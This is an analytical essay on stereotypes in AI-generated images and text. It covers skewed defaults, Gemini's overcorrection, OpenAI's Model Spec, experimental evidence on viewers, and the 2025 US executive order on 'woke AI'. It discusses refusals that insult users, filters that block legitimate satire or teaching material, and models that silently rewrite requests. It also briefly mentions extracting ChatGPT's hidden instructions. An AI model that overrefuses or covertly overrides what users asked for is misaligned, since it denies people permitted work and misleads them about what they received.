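A claim can spread without anybody stating it. If a teacher says that "even a girl could solve this", the sentence makes sense only if one assumes that girls are bad at such problems. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), David Lewis pointed out that listeners tend to supply a missing assumption automatically so that the conversation can continue, a process he called accommodation. Rae Langton, in *Blocking as Counter-Speech* (2018), examined how harmful assumptions spread in this way and how listeners can stop them. A listener who asks the teacher "What do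 you mean, *even* a girl?" makes the assumption explicit, so the teacher has to defend it or drop it.

A person who requests a stereotype knows it is there, but a skewed default is more like an unstated assumption. Someone who asks for a bedtime story set in a hospital will follow the plot and may not notice that the nurse is Emily and the surgeon is James. In *Scorekeeping in a Pornographic Language Game* (1999), Langton and Caroline West made a related point about fiction, that readers know a story's events are invented but take much of its background to be true of the real world. The division is similar in a generated story, where the user chooses what the story is about and the model supplies most of the background.

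OpenAI relies on this kind of visibility in its rules on extremist material. If a user asks for an example of propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites" and for an explanation of the harm, the model may quote an antisemitic leaflet from the 1930s, as long as it identifies the leaflet as propaganda and explains what is wrong with it. Quoting the same sentence and adding only that it was a common slogan violates the rules.

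The account fits stories better than pictures. A portrait of one male doctor implies nothing about doctors in general, so any false impression can build up only over many portraits. For pictures, the argument from visibility therefore depends on the argument from scale and applies mainly to people who see a lot of generated images.

The premise also holds less well for people who never saw the prompt. Most viewers will recognise a cartoon Frenchman with a beret and onions as a cliché, but nothing marks a photorealistic old man with a beard as one once the user has posted the image online. Defenders could limit the premise to stereotypes that are recognisable without the prompt, such as caricatures and labelled teaching examples, but they would then have to justify the photorealistic ones on other grounds. Even a recognised stereotype may influence what people believe, which would weaken the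 premise further.

### What users meant

Google defended its aims by appealing to what users want. Raghavan wrote that people who ask for football players, or for someone walking a dog, may want to see a range of people, and he linked this to Gemini having users all over the world. Someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get an accurate answer.

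This argument is attractive because it gives one reason to reject both skewed defaults and overcorrection, which is that users don't get what they meant. This happens when a user who wanted varied football players gets eleven near-identical ones, and when a user who asked for the founding fathers gets a diverse group. If reading the prompt properly leads to both fairness and accuracy, Google doesn't have to weigh one against the other.

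The argument justifies granting requests much better than it justifies correcting defaults. Most people who want one picture of a doctor for a leaflet will accept any doctor who looks competent, so if the generator draws men nine times in ten, most of them will get a man and have no complaint. Google's point about a range works for a set of pictures, because a user choosing between four alternatives is better off with four different people than with the same man four times. But a picture of one doctor can't show a range, and evening out the default across a million such pictures won't make most recipients happier. The reason to even it out has to be the effect on other people, which is the earlier argument about scale.

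A skewed default can fail some users even when they want only one picture. A doctor in Lagos who asks for a picture of a doctor may imagine someone like herself and not think to say so. An even global mix would rarely help her, because it would usually show a doctor from somewhere else. If the aim is to give users what they meant, the best default would depend on who is asking, and the developer would have to guess from a user's location or earlier conversations. The same method would show more pictures of white people to a user who seems to prefer them. A developer that wants to avoid this needs a reason for its defaults other than user satisfaction.

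### What a refusal implies

OpenAI relaxed several restrictions when it released a new image generator in ChatGPT in March 2025. Joanne Jang, who then led the company's work on model behaviour, explained the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). The model had previously refused requests such as "make this person's eyes look more Asian" and "make this person heavier". Jang argued that these refusals unintentionally implied that the features themselves were offensive. An Asian user trying to correct a portrait that looked European would in effect have been told that their own eyes were inappropriate.

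The argument is convincing for requests that name an attribute, but much weaker for requests that name a stereotype. Refusing to draw an Asian person implies something insulting about Asian people, whereas refusing to draw "a stereotypical Asian person" implies only that the stereotype is offensive, which many Asian people would agree with. Jang's example is also ambiguous, because a bully editing a classmate's photograph could type the same words. The request and the photograph are often not enough to determine which kind of user is asking.

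Jang's broader argument does extend to stereotypes. She thought that staff at AI companies shouldn't decide what people may create, and that they had repeatedly failed to foresee what users would do with a new feature. She also argued that weighing every joke against its worst possible use undervalues the small pleasure most people get from it, and that nobody can count the good uses a refusal prevented. In February 2025, OpenAI had similarly announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that people should be able to explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions".

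Jang judged offensive requests by whether the staff's discomfort came from their own preferences or from potential for real-world harm. This rules out refusals based on taste, but it won't persuade people who regard demeaning pictures as real-world harm. For public figures, OpenAI chose not to judge who was important enough to need protection, and set up an opt-out list for anyone its models could depict. But no individual Scot can opt out of pictures of "a stereotypical Scot", and it's hard to see who could do so for all Scots.

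### What "the user asked" can excuse

If a request were enough to justify any output, users could obtain material that incites hatred just by asking for it. OpenAI addresses this by giving each rule in its Model Spec an *authority level*, which determines who can override it. The October 2025 version has five levels.

| Authority level | Who can override the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | No hateful content about protected groups |
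| System | OpenAI, through a system message | No erotica or extreme gore, outside contexts such as news or art |
| Developer | A developer who builds on the model, explicitly | No definitive medical or legal advice |
| User | A user or developer, explicitly | No gratuitous abuse |
| Guideline | A user or developer, even by implication | No swearing |

The two lowest levels differ in whether a request can override them by implication. Someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly overridden the guideline against swearing, because realistic pirates swear. Overriding the rule against abuse takes an explicit request. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user complains that a coworker types slowly, and the model violates the rule by adding a sarcastic remark about him. In another, a short and balding computer science professor asks the model to roast him. The approved answer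 says that his hairline is "receding faster than a calculus student's will to live during finals", and refusing is the violation. OpenAI therefore forbids unrequested mockery but expects the model to provide it on request, which is the same division that the view makes for stereotypes.

The roast is an easy case, however, because the professor is both the person who asked and the target, so his request shows that he is willing to hear the jokes. A request for a stereotypical Scot shows that the user is willing to see one, but not whether Scots object to the portrayal.

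Two roommate advertisements show where OpenAI stops deferring to the user. Both seek someone fun and active for a flat in Brooklyn. If the user adds "No parents", the model should write the advertisement as requested. If the user adds "No white people", the model should leave out that exclusion, write the rest, and tell the user that it did so because the exclusion would be discriminatory. The rule against hateful content covers race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability and similar characteristics. Being a parent evidently doesn't count, although US federal housing law protects families with children as well as racial groups. A parent looking for a room might disagree with where OpenAI drew the line.

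Neither advertisement contains a stereotype. They concern who gets a room, and the objection to the racial exclusion would stand even if the wording were polite. But with stereotypes, as with the advertisements, a request doesn't settle the matter, because it answers only the complaint that the user got something they hadn't chosen. Someone who didn't make the request, such as a white person reading the advertisement, may still have a complaint.

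The view therefore needs a limit based on harm to people other than the user, and that limit must apply however explicit the request is. OpenAI sets its limit at slurs, insults and language that demeans or dehumanises a protected group, with an exception for critical or educational uses. The Frenchman with onions would probably be allowed. A picture of "a typical Roma pickpocket" probably would not, because it presents theft as a trait of an ethnic group. Careful people could disagree about whether the thrifty Scot demeans anyone, because calling someone stingy is mildly insulting, but the joke is old and many Scots tell it themselves. The limit can still be useful despite such borderline cases, but a developer that stretches "demeans" to cover every unflattering generalisation has in practice stopped permitting requests for stereotypes.

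The same limit can't decide which defaults to correct. A single picture of a male doctor demeans nobody, but a million of them add up to a skew. A defender of the view therefore needs two tests, one for how bad a single output is and another for the pattern across outputs. Requested outputs only have to pass the first, because users who ask for stereotypes are choosing the pattern themselves.

Anthropic's constitution, by contrast, has a short list of absolute prohibitions, including ones on weapons capable of mass casualties and sexual material involving children. Hateful content isn't on the list, so Claude has to weigh the harm of each demeaning request against its value. Users can also change some of Claude's defaults, for example by asking for profanity or harsh feedback. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes OpenAI's rules of action from Anthropic's emphasis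 on character and virtue. For stereotypes, OpenAI's method makes it easier to predict which requests will be refused, while Anthropic's leaves more room for a novelist who needs a convincing bigoted narrator.

### The October 2026 revision

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The company explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions run out. A prompt that leaves an attribute unspecified is a small example of this.

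Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found the hierarchy of rules fundamentally unchanged. Users can still override user-level rules explicitly and guidelines implicitly. OpenAI did change its explanation of the root level's purpose, putting less emphasis on physical harm and more on privacy and breaking the law. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, and that the firm limits apply only where people need protection.

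The most relevant addition is guidance on what a model may infer about a user. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a user can explicitly ask the model to take a particular perspective, but that the model shouldn't assume the user wants one because it thinks they would like to hear it. Mowshowitz quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". This would count against silently turning the founding fathers into a diverse group. It is less clear that it counts against varying the doctors, because the model has to choose something when the user has expressed no preference.

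The new guidance also limits personalised defaults. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article about the Spec's section on memory and context, the model should separate what a user said from what it has inferred, and an inferred preference can never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. The model also shouldn't treat a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. If a user asked for "a stereotypical Scot" yesterday and types "a Scot" today, the model therefore shouldn't assume that the user still wants the stereotype. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so this user may still get the kilt and bagpipes.

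## The case for restricting requested stereotypes too

A Scot who sees that picture of a kilt and bagpipes on a travel website can't tell whether the user typed "a stereotypical Scot" or only "a Scot", and visitors to the site get the same impression of Scots either way. Critics therefore want developers to restrict requested stereotypes as well as defaults. Developers correct skewed defaults because the images harm a group's standing. If a requested image does the same harm, the critics argue, a developer can't coherently correct the default but allow the request.

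The critics can accept that users who request a stereotype have no complaint about receiving it. But the concern about representational harm is mainly for the people depicted, and the effect on later viewers depends on what they see and know, and they seldom know the prompt.

### From one request to millions of views

The wide reach of some requested stereotypes is a reason to restrict them, even though skewed defaults are probably more common. Some people request stereotypes in order to publish them as widely as possible, while a default portrait of a doctor may end up in a single leaflet. *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop garnering millions of views*, by the American watchdog group Media Matters, describes a TikTok video with 14.2 million views in which a white police officer spots a Black person and starts shooting. In the earlier example of a million requests for a doctor,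 the 400,000 surplus images of men would need about 35 views each to match that.

Generative AI also changes who makes such material, because it reduces the skill and effort required. A racist cartoon used to require someone who could draw, and a staged video required actors. Now a user can type a sentence, see how the result performs and try dozens of variations the same day. Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business* (2025) points out that TikTok and other platforms let users earn money from interactions, so a video that makes people angry can be profitable. A developer who considers such requests one at a time might find each too minor to refuse, even if the results together flood a platform.

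In October 2025, while a government shutdown threatened food aid in the United States, a TikTok video made with Sora, OpenAI's video app, showed a woman telling a television reporter about selling her food stamps for cash, which is a crime. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) reports that in a New York Times analysis of more than 3,000 users' comments, nearly two-thirds of the commenters responded as if the video were real. Commenters aren't typical viewers, and the Times used AI tools to help classify them, so the share among all viewers could be quite different. Professionals made the same mistake. OECD's *Fox News Spreads Misinformation After Airing Racist AI-Generated SNAP Videos* (2025) records that Fox News reported fabricated videos of Black women misusing food stamps as real before it issued a correction.

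Whoever made these videos almost certainly asked for depictions of fraud, but the model may have supplied the women's race by default. A rule that treats requests and defaults differently would then have to treat the fraud and the race differently within the same video.

People who would allow requested stereotypes can reply that the problem here is deception, which OpenAI prohibits on Sora whether or not a stereotype is involved. Deception explains much of the harm, but perhaps not all of it. Axios describes a user who recognized that a food-stamp video was fake but still encouraged others to share it because it matched the user's views about fraud.

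### False beliefs, demeaning pictures and individuals

Stereotypes can wrong people in several ways, and who asked for the stereotype matters more to some of these wrongs than to others. In *Stereotypes and Stereotyping* (2004), the philosopher Lawrence Blum defined stereotypes as false or misleading generalisations that people hold in a way that resists counter-evidence. On this account, the obvious danger of a stereotyped picture is that it gives people a false belief or reinforces one they already have. A request does not protect later viewers, who may not realise that the picture shows a stereotype.

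People also form some false beliefs from very few examples. In *The Original Sin of Cognition* (2017), Sarah-Jane Leslie discussed generics, which are general statements without a quantity, such as "tigers have stripes". She noted that people accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" although about 99% of mosquitoes don't. A few cases are enough when the trait is dangerous, and she argued that this habit helps explain prejudiced claims such as "Muslims are terrorists". Her argument concerns sentences, but if pictures work similarly, a few images of Roma pickpockets could do more damage than thousands of images of male doctors. Hostile users are likely to request threatening traits, so such an effect would weaken the argument that defaults matter more because there are more of them.

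Other work by Leslie is less helpful to the critics. In *Cultural Transmission of Social Essentialism* (2012), she, Marjorie Rhodes and Christina Tworek showed people a picture book about an invented group called Zarpies. Some heard that "Zarpies" were afraid of ladybirds, and others heard this only about "this Zarpie". The pictures were the same, but four-year-olds and adults who heard the general version were more likely to treat the group's traits as inborn. So the words around a picture can change what people learn from it. This helps defenders of requests only if the words stay with the picture, and prompts usually don't.

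An image or video can demean people without changing what anyone believes. Media Matters describes a video of a monkey with a gold chain, a bucket of fried chicken and a name that mocks African American names. Viewers know the monkey isn't real, and a factual correction would not make the video less insulting. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby et al., 2023) lists demeaning a group and stereotyping it as separate representational harms.

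Deborah Hellman argued in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that whether an act demeans someone depends on its social meaning in context, and that the actor's intentions don't settle the matter. The maker's identity can be part of that context. For *The Liberation of Aunt Jemima* (1972), the Black artist Betye Saar took a racist figurine of a smiling maid and gave it a rifle. The same figurine without the rifle, on a white family's kitchen shelf, meant something else. The identity of the person who requests a picture can therefore affect whether it demeans, but only for viewers who know that identity or can work it out, as Saar's viewers can from the work itself.

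People also complain that stereotyping fails to treat them as individuals. *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Erin Beeghly, 2018) concludes that this idea can't explain what makes stereotyping wrong in general. A doctor who offers breast screening because of a patient's age and sex, for example, is relying on a generalisation about a group, but the patient has no grounds for complaint. The idea fits generated pictures especially badly, because an invented Scot is not a person whom anybody could fail to treat as an individual.

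Who makes the request matters a great deal when users upload photographs of real people. In 2023 Rona Wang, an Asian American student, asked an image tool to make her photograph look professional, and it gave her lighter skin and blue eyes, which she had not requested. If she had requested those changes herself, she would have had little reason to complain that the tool ignored who she was, but a classmate who requested them would have wronged her.

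An invented person can still affect how viewers treat real people. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026), a study of AI companions with an assigned race, describes stereotypes as political because they limit the options of the stereotyped group. Generated pictures can do this only if they change what people think or do.

### Experiments on viewers

The best-known experiment used search results instead of AI output. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, recruited a nationally representative sample of 450 Americans, of whom 423 finished the task. One group searched Google for images of 22 occupations, and another searched for text about them. A control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. All participants rated the gender they associated with each occupation on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

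Ratings in the image group were on average 0.06 further from zero than in either other group. This is a modest difference, 6% of the distance between no gender association and a complete one, but some occupations shifted much more. For example, the text group rated "model" at −0.32 and the image group rated it at −0.62. Guilbeault and colleagues also found stronger implicit bias in the image group than in the control group, including three days later, but they describe those results only as suggestive. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* reports a later experiment with 459 people, in which image searches also amplified age-related gender bias in beliefs and hiring preferences.

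Experiments with AI output point the same way. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that when researchers asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of a financial manager, 85% showed white men. The researchers then repeatedly showed 100 people photographs of six faces of different races and genders and asked who was most likely to be a financial manager. Among those who then saw the AI pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, the share of choices that went to the white man rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. The choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns didn't change significantly. The difference between the groups was 0.46 standard deviations, somewhat below the conventional medium effect.

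The participants knew that the pictures of managers came from an AI system, and they shifted anyway. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) tested directly whether such knowledge matters, in four preregistered experiments. Each participant saw six generated pictures and then estimated a percentage, such as how many Middle Eastern men have beards. Some saw six bearded men, and others a more varied set. Half the groups were told that an AI had made the pictures, and the other half that an artist had.

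Compared with the 135 people per question who saw no pictures, people who saw the uniform sets gave more stereotyped estimates on three of the four questions, and people who saw the varied sets gave less stereotyped estimates on all four. The stated source made no significant difference, but AlDahoul and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a medium effect, so they could have missed a small one. Participants may also have treated the six pictures as a hint about the right answer, which would be a weaker effect than a lasting change of belief.

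Other evidence about labels is mixed. In another task in the feedback-loop study, people judged whether groups of faces looked mostly happy or sad. When an AI system disagreed with them, they changed their answer 33% of the time if they knew it was an AI and 17% of the time if they thought it was another person. By contrast, *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) suggests its results may reflect distrust of AI.

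*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing requested stereotypes. In four experiments, 782 people chose character traits for photographs of strangers, first alone and then with what they believed was an AI's advice. Advice that matched gender stereotypes made their choices more stereotyped, while advice that contradicted the stereotypes reversed the bias. In the second experiment, participants absorbed 46% of the bias in stereotyped advice and 29% of the bias in advice that contradicted stereotypes.

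For the last two experiments, the researchers had GPT-3.5 turn lists of gendered traits into character descriptions, which also amplified participants' bias. These requested stereotypes therefore influenced people who did not know about the request, as the critics would predict. However, participants believed the advice was a genuine analysis of each face, which made it more persuasive than a joke picture would be. The advice also stayed on the screen while they chose, so the experiments measured how far people followed it, not whether they still believed it afterwards.

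Generated pictures may also affect how people treat real job applicants. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) had 570 US adults evaluate job candidates. People who had seen profiles with very attractive AI-generated faces advanced 72.5% of the real candidates to an interview, while people who had seen only real faces advanced 77.4%. Trustworthiness ratings fell by 0.17 points. The experiment shows that generated faces can have side effects on real people, but it used faces selected for attractiveness, so it doesn't show that ethnic or gender stereotypes have such effects.

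None of these experiments compares requested with unrequested stereotypes. AlDahoul and colleagues' design could test the difference with one more group, who would see the six bearded men and be told that a user had asked for stereotypes. If their estimates rose as much as everyone else's, that would weaken the argument that people discount stereotypes they recognise. If their estimates didn't rise, the request would matter, but only for viewers who heard about it. Research on users provides some indirect evidence. In *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content*, which reports five experiments with 2,994 US adults, Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025) found that awareness of AI stereotypes could lead people to avoid choosing harmful ones but did not stop them from choosing ones they considered harmless.

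### Why people need stereotypes on request

In July 2008 the New Yorker published a cover by Barry Blitt that showed Barack Obama in a turban and Michelle Obama with a rifle, bumping fists in the Oval Office while an American flag burned in the fireplace. Blitt was mocking the people who spread rumours about the Obamas, and he could not have done so without depicting those rumours. Obama's campaign called the cover tasteless and offensive. A generator that refuses every stereotype would refuse to produce this cover, along with most political cartoons about prejudice.

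Critics and teachers also need examples. The Jim Crow Museum in Michigan uses a large collection of racist objects to teach visitors about racism, and a description of a minstrel poster is a poor substitute for seeing it. Teachers can often use originals, but a lesson on how propaganda works may need a new example that pupils haven't seen. Historical fiction needs offensive images too, because a film set in Berlin in 1938 will look false if the posters on the walls are inoffensive.

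Software that detects hate speech has to learn from examples. For *ToxiGen* (2022), Thomas Hartvigsen and colleagues used GPT-3 to write about 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups. They wanted toxic statements without slurs, which detectors often miss, and harmless ones that mention minorities, which detectors often flag by mistake. Training on this collection made a detector better at recognising toxic text written by people. If GPT-3 had refused to write the toxic half, the groups that such detectors are supposed to protect would have been worse off.

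Refusals can also insult the people they are meant to protect, as Jang argued about requests to make someone's eyes look more Asian. Automated filters make this worse when they misread a group's own speech. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. A filter with similar faults might block a Black comedian's joke about a stereotype but allow a racist joke that is politely worded.

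### What OpenAI's "Hate" results measure

OpenAI already bans hateful images, even when users request them, and publishes results from its tests of that ban. Before releasing ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September 2026, OpenAI tested its two new image models and the previous system on prompts in a category called "Hate".

| Outcome | ChatGPT Images 2.0 (previous) | GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst (new) | GPT-Image-2.5-Flare (new) |
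|---|---|---|---|
| Safe image | 82.7% | 87.7% | 89.5% |
| Blocked | 16.9% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| Unsafe image shown | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |

The new models produced safe images more often, so the filters blocked less, but the share of unsafe images that got through didn't change. Across all categories, that share was between 1.09% and 1.64%. OpenAI wrote the prompts to provoke violations and warns that the figures don't measure how often such prompts occur in ordinary use. Automated graders applied the labels and may have made mistakes.

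These figures provide little information about mild stereotypes. An image of a thrifty Scot probably breaks none of OpenAI's rules, so the test would count it as safe. The results also don't show whether users with good reasons for their requests got what they needed. OpenAI doesn't report how often the filters block satire or teaching material, and a filter could score better on this test by blocking more of both.

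A system can also spare users a refusal by changing the request, as ChatGPT Images 2.0 does in thinking mode. In tests across all categories, OpenAI found that 22.0% of images from the standard mode broke OpenAI's rules before filtering, compared with 6.7% from thinking mode. But if the film designer asks for a Nazi poster and gets a harmless one with no explanation, the system has overridden the request much as Gemini did.

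### Judging by purpose or by audience

A developer could permit stereotypes only for good purposes, such as satire and teaching. This would serve Blitt and the film designer better than a ban. However, anyone can type "for a history lesson", and the system usually can't check whether that's true. The critics' original argument also applies to this rule, because later viewers see neither the purpose nor the prompt. A photorealistic video of a woman selling food stamps would mislead people on TikTok even if a teacher had made it for a lesson on misinformation.

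A rule based on audience would depend on what people would take from the picture if they saw it without the prompt. The food-stamp interview fails this test no matter who requested it. A cartoon Frenchman with onions passes, since most viewers recognise the cliché. The photorealistic old man produced for "a stereotypical Indian person" is a borderline case, but the system could offer a cartoon version or put a caption in the picture. A watermark would not be enough. The Star describes companies that remove watermarks, and dozens of Sora videos that appeared on YouTube without the automatic label.

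This seems better than either a ban or a purpose rule at preventing false beliefs. It needs a separate limit for demeaning content, because the monkey with the fried chicken is degrading even though it is obviously not real. It also works badly for detector training, since that material looks terrible out of context but is not intended for the public. Developers could give vetted researchers separate access, though small or independent groups would then have to apply for it.

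Audiences can misread even obvious satire. The American sitcom *All in the Family* mocked its bigoted main character, Archie Bunker. In *Archie Bunker's Bigotry* (1974), Neil Vidmar and Milton Rokeach found that prejudiced viewers were more likely than others to admire Archie and to think that he won the arguments. An audience rule meant to protect those viewers from their own reading of the show would require refusing the satire as well.

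## The case against correcting defaults

Another group of critics thinks that developers who correct defaults show the same distrust of the public as those who refuse satire because some viewers may misread it. Jang defended OpenAI's looser image rules partly by arguing that staff at AI companies shouldn't decide what people may create. If OpenAI trusts users to ask for a stereotype when they want one, these critics argue, it should also trust them to ask for a woman doctor, and not adjust the mix of men and women when they don't.

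Some people who oppose correcting defaults think a model should reflect its training data, some think it should match real statistics, and others think any demographic adjustment is a political choice that a company shouldn't make for its users. People often give these reasons together, but they lead to different results. Suppose women are 40% of the doctors in a hypothetical country, 25% of the doctors in a model's training pictures, and 10% of the doctors the model draws. Someone who wants the model to reflect its data should want it to draw 25%, and someone who wants it to match the country should want 40%. Only someone who objects to any adjustment should want to leave it at 10%.

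### Reflecting the training data

When an AI tool gave Rona Wang lighter skin and blue eyes in a professional headshot, many people online saw nothing to fix. Luu's *A discussion of discussions on AI bias* collects their comments, including "AI trained on stock photo of 'professionals' makes her white. Are we surprised?" The commenters were anonymous, and prominent people who trace bias to data don't usually go on to defend it. In 2020, after a program turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a white man, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, explained the fault by writing that "ML systems are biased when data is biased" and that the same program trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

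Suhail Doshi, the chief executive of Playground AI, whose tool Wang had used, defended it differently, asking the Boston Globe whether rolling a 1 once shows that a die is loaded. He was right that one picture shows little, so Luu, who is Vietnamese American, ran more trials with his own profile photos. The tool usually made him white when he gave it a pale winter photo. With a darker summer photo, it generally made him South Asian or African, occasionally Chinese and never Vietnamese. The test was small and informal, but it makes chance an unlikely explanation for Wang's picture.

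Luu objects that the commenters treat an explanation of the error as a reason not to fix it. He imagines a garage whose chatbot turns a booking for winter tyres into an oil change because oil changes are the most common appointment, a mistake nobody would defend. The comparison works for Wang, who gave the tool a photograph of herself. It works less well for "a doctor", because the user hasn't specified what the doctor looks like. If a customer asked the garage only for "an appointment", an oil change would be a reasonable guess.

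The best reason to treat the training data as a standard is that nobody at the developer chose its proportions. A developer that sticks to them has fewer chances to introduce its own opinions. But the proportions come from what people photographed, captioned and put online, and it isn't obvious why those people's habits should determine what doctors look like in everyone else's pictures.

### Matching real statistics

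Another of Luu's commenters thought we should expect a white face because Asians "only make up 7.3% of the US population". Luu asks why a service with users around the world should assume they all live in the United States. Even for American users, the figure doesn't support the conclusion. A model that matched it would draw an Asian person in about one picture in fourteen, and it wouldn't turn an Asian woman into a white one.

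Better-known people usually make the argument in terms of truth. Elon Musk, later one of Gemini's loudest critics, said in 2023 that he wanted to build "a maximum truth-seeking AI". Truth is a clear standard for a picture of George Washington, but for "a doctor" it has to apply to the whole set of pictures. Somebody then has to count the doctors and adjust the model to meet it.

The view that pictures should match real statistics is an odd argument against correction, because developers who correct defaults have also tried to match real populations. When OpenAI added words to DALL·E 2 prompts in 2022, it weighted them by the world's population. BGR's *Google Gemini Product Lead's Resurfaced Tweets May Explain The Chatbot's 'Forced Diversity'* quotes Jack Krawczyk, who led work on Gemini, explaining that Google designed its image generation to "reflect our global user base". People who want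 pictures to match the American workforce disagree with both companies about which population to count. They object to correction itself only when a developer goes past the real share, for example by drawing equal numbers of men and women in a mostly male occupation.

### A choice that belongs to users

In December 2023 the ethicist Derek Leben extracted instructions from ChatGPT that required it to assign people different ancestries with "EQUAL probability". Popular AI (2026), in *ChatGPT image bias*, calls this "a policy choice", because no single rule can match the population of every country, profession and historical setting. The instruction was gone by January 2024, and the users whose pictures it changed were not involved in adding or removing it.

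Gemini's images turned this complaint into a political cause. According to the Australian Academy of the Humanities, conservative commentators took them as evidence that a "woke" agenda had infiltrated Google and was rewriting history. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported that Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, had asked Google's parent company for "all documents and communications" about Gemini's inputs and content moderation, including any about diversity. Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, was also seeking internal documents.

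A year later, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance recalled image generators "trying to tell us that George Washington was black". He promised the Trump administration would keep American AI free from ideological bias, and said the country could "trust our people to think, to consume information, to develop their own ideas". Mannes notes in *The Veep Speaks AI, but to whom?* that Vance had also called for limited regulation, and describes perfectly neutral AI as "a shibboleth". Reason's writer also disliked Google's pictures but opposed government intervention. The Reason article quotes LeCun, who hoped open models would produce "a free and diverse set of AI assistants", comparable to a free press.

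Vance's example of a Black Washington is weaker than it sounds as an argument against correcting defaults, because defenders of correction also reject that kind of overcorrection. Krawczyk's post supports the critics better. In it, he also wrote that Google would continue to reflect its global user base in responses to "open ended prompts", such as a person walking a dog. Google intended that adjustment and was prepared to defend it, so it would be unfair to dismiss criticism of it as a complaint about a bug.

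### The executive order of July 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. Its full text appears in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order covers only what federal agencies buy, and Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. Agencies may buy only large language models that developers have built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles":

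- *Truth-seeking*: models must answer truthfully when users seek facts or analysis, prioritise historical accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- *Ideological neutrality*: models must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

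Contracts must make the vendor pay for removing a model if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke these terms and didn't fix the problem in a reasonable time.

The order's first example is Gemini, which Trump called only "one major AI model." He wrote that it had changed the race or sex of popes, founding fathers and Vikings because its training put DEI ahead of accuracy. *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a White House fact sheet issued the same day, repeats the example. Google had described the loss of accuracy as an accident. In Trump's account, Google had been willing to sacrifice accuracy for DEI, which makes the case look like evidence against the aim of correcting defaults as well as the way Google pursued it.

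The order partly distinguishes requested output from defaults. Its neutrality principle makes an exception for judgments the user prompted, which covers any judgment in a picture of "a stereotypical Scot". When the prompt is open, the order treats corrections and defaults unequally. Trump's definition of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", which seems to describe any attempt to vary the doctors a model draws. It doesn't describe a model that draws nearly all doctors as men because of its captions, and nobody intentionally encoded a judgment in that model.

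A vendor that wants to vary the doctors may still be able to do so openly. The exception also covers judgments readily accessible to the user, and the order directed the White House budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. It is less clear whether disclosure would excuse a "manipulation" under the principle's other sentence, which has no exception.

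The rule also may not fully cover the example. The order defines a large language model as one that generates "natural-language responses", which would include the part of Gemini that wrote prompts but probably not the image generator that drew the founding fathers.

### What agencies have to do now

The budget office issued its guidance on 11 December 2025, about three weeks after its 120-day deadline. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to include the principles in every new order for a language model, and in existing contracts where practicable. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures and give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it.

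When Vought, who directs the office, restated the neutrality principle, he left out the words "such as DEI" and the Gemini example. For image and voice tools, agencies need only use the guidance "where practicable" when they decide what documents to request. For language models, they must ask for an acceptable use policy, a summary card for the model, system or data, user instructions, and a way for users to send feedback. An agency that wants more can ask about system prompts, filters and the vendor's own bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics.

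These requests would reveal corrections more reliably than they would reveal skewed defaults. An agency can read a system prompt that tells a model to vary people's ancestry, but if a model draws only male doctors by default, there is no instruction to read, and the agency will learn of the skew only if somebody has tested for it. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the guidance for relying on vendors to evaluate themselves and for being lenient about existing contracts. Hickok's organisation was part of a coalition that had warned the budget office that Grok, the model made by Musk's xAI, was neither objective nor neutral, but the government continued to expand its use of Grok.

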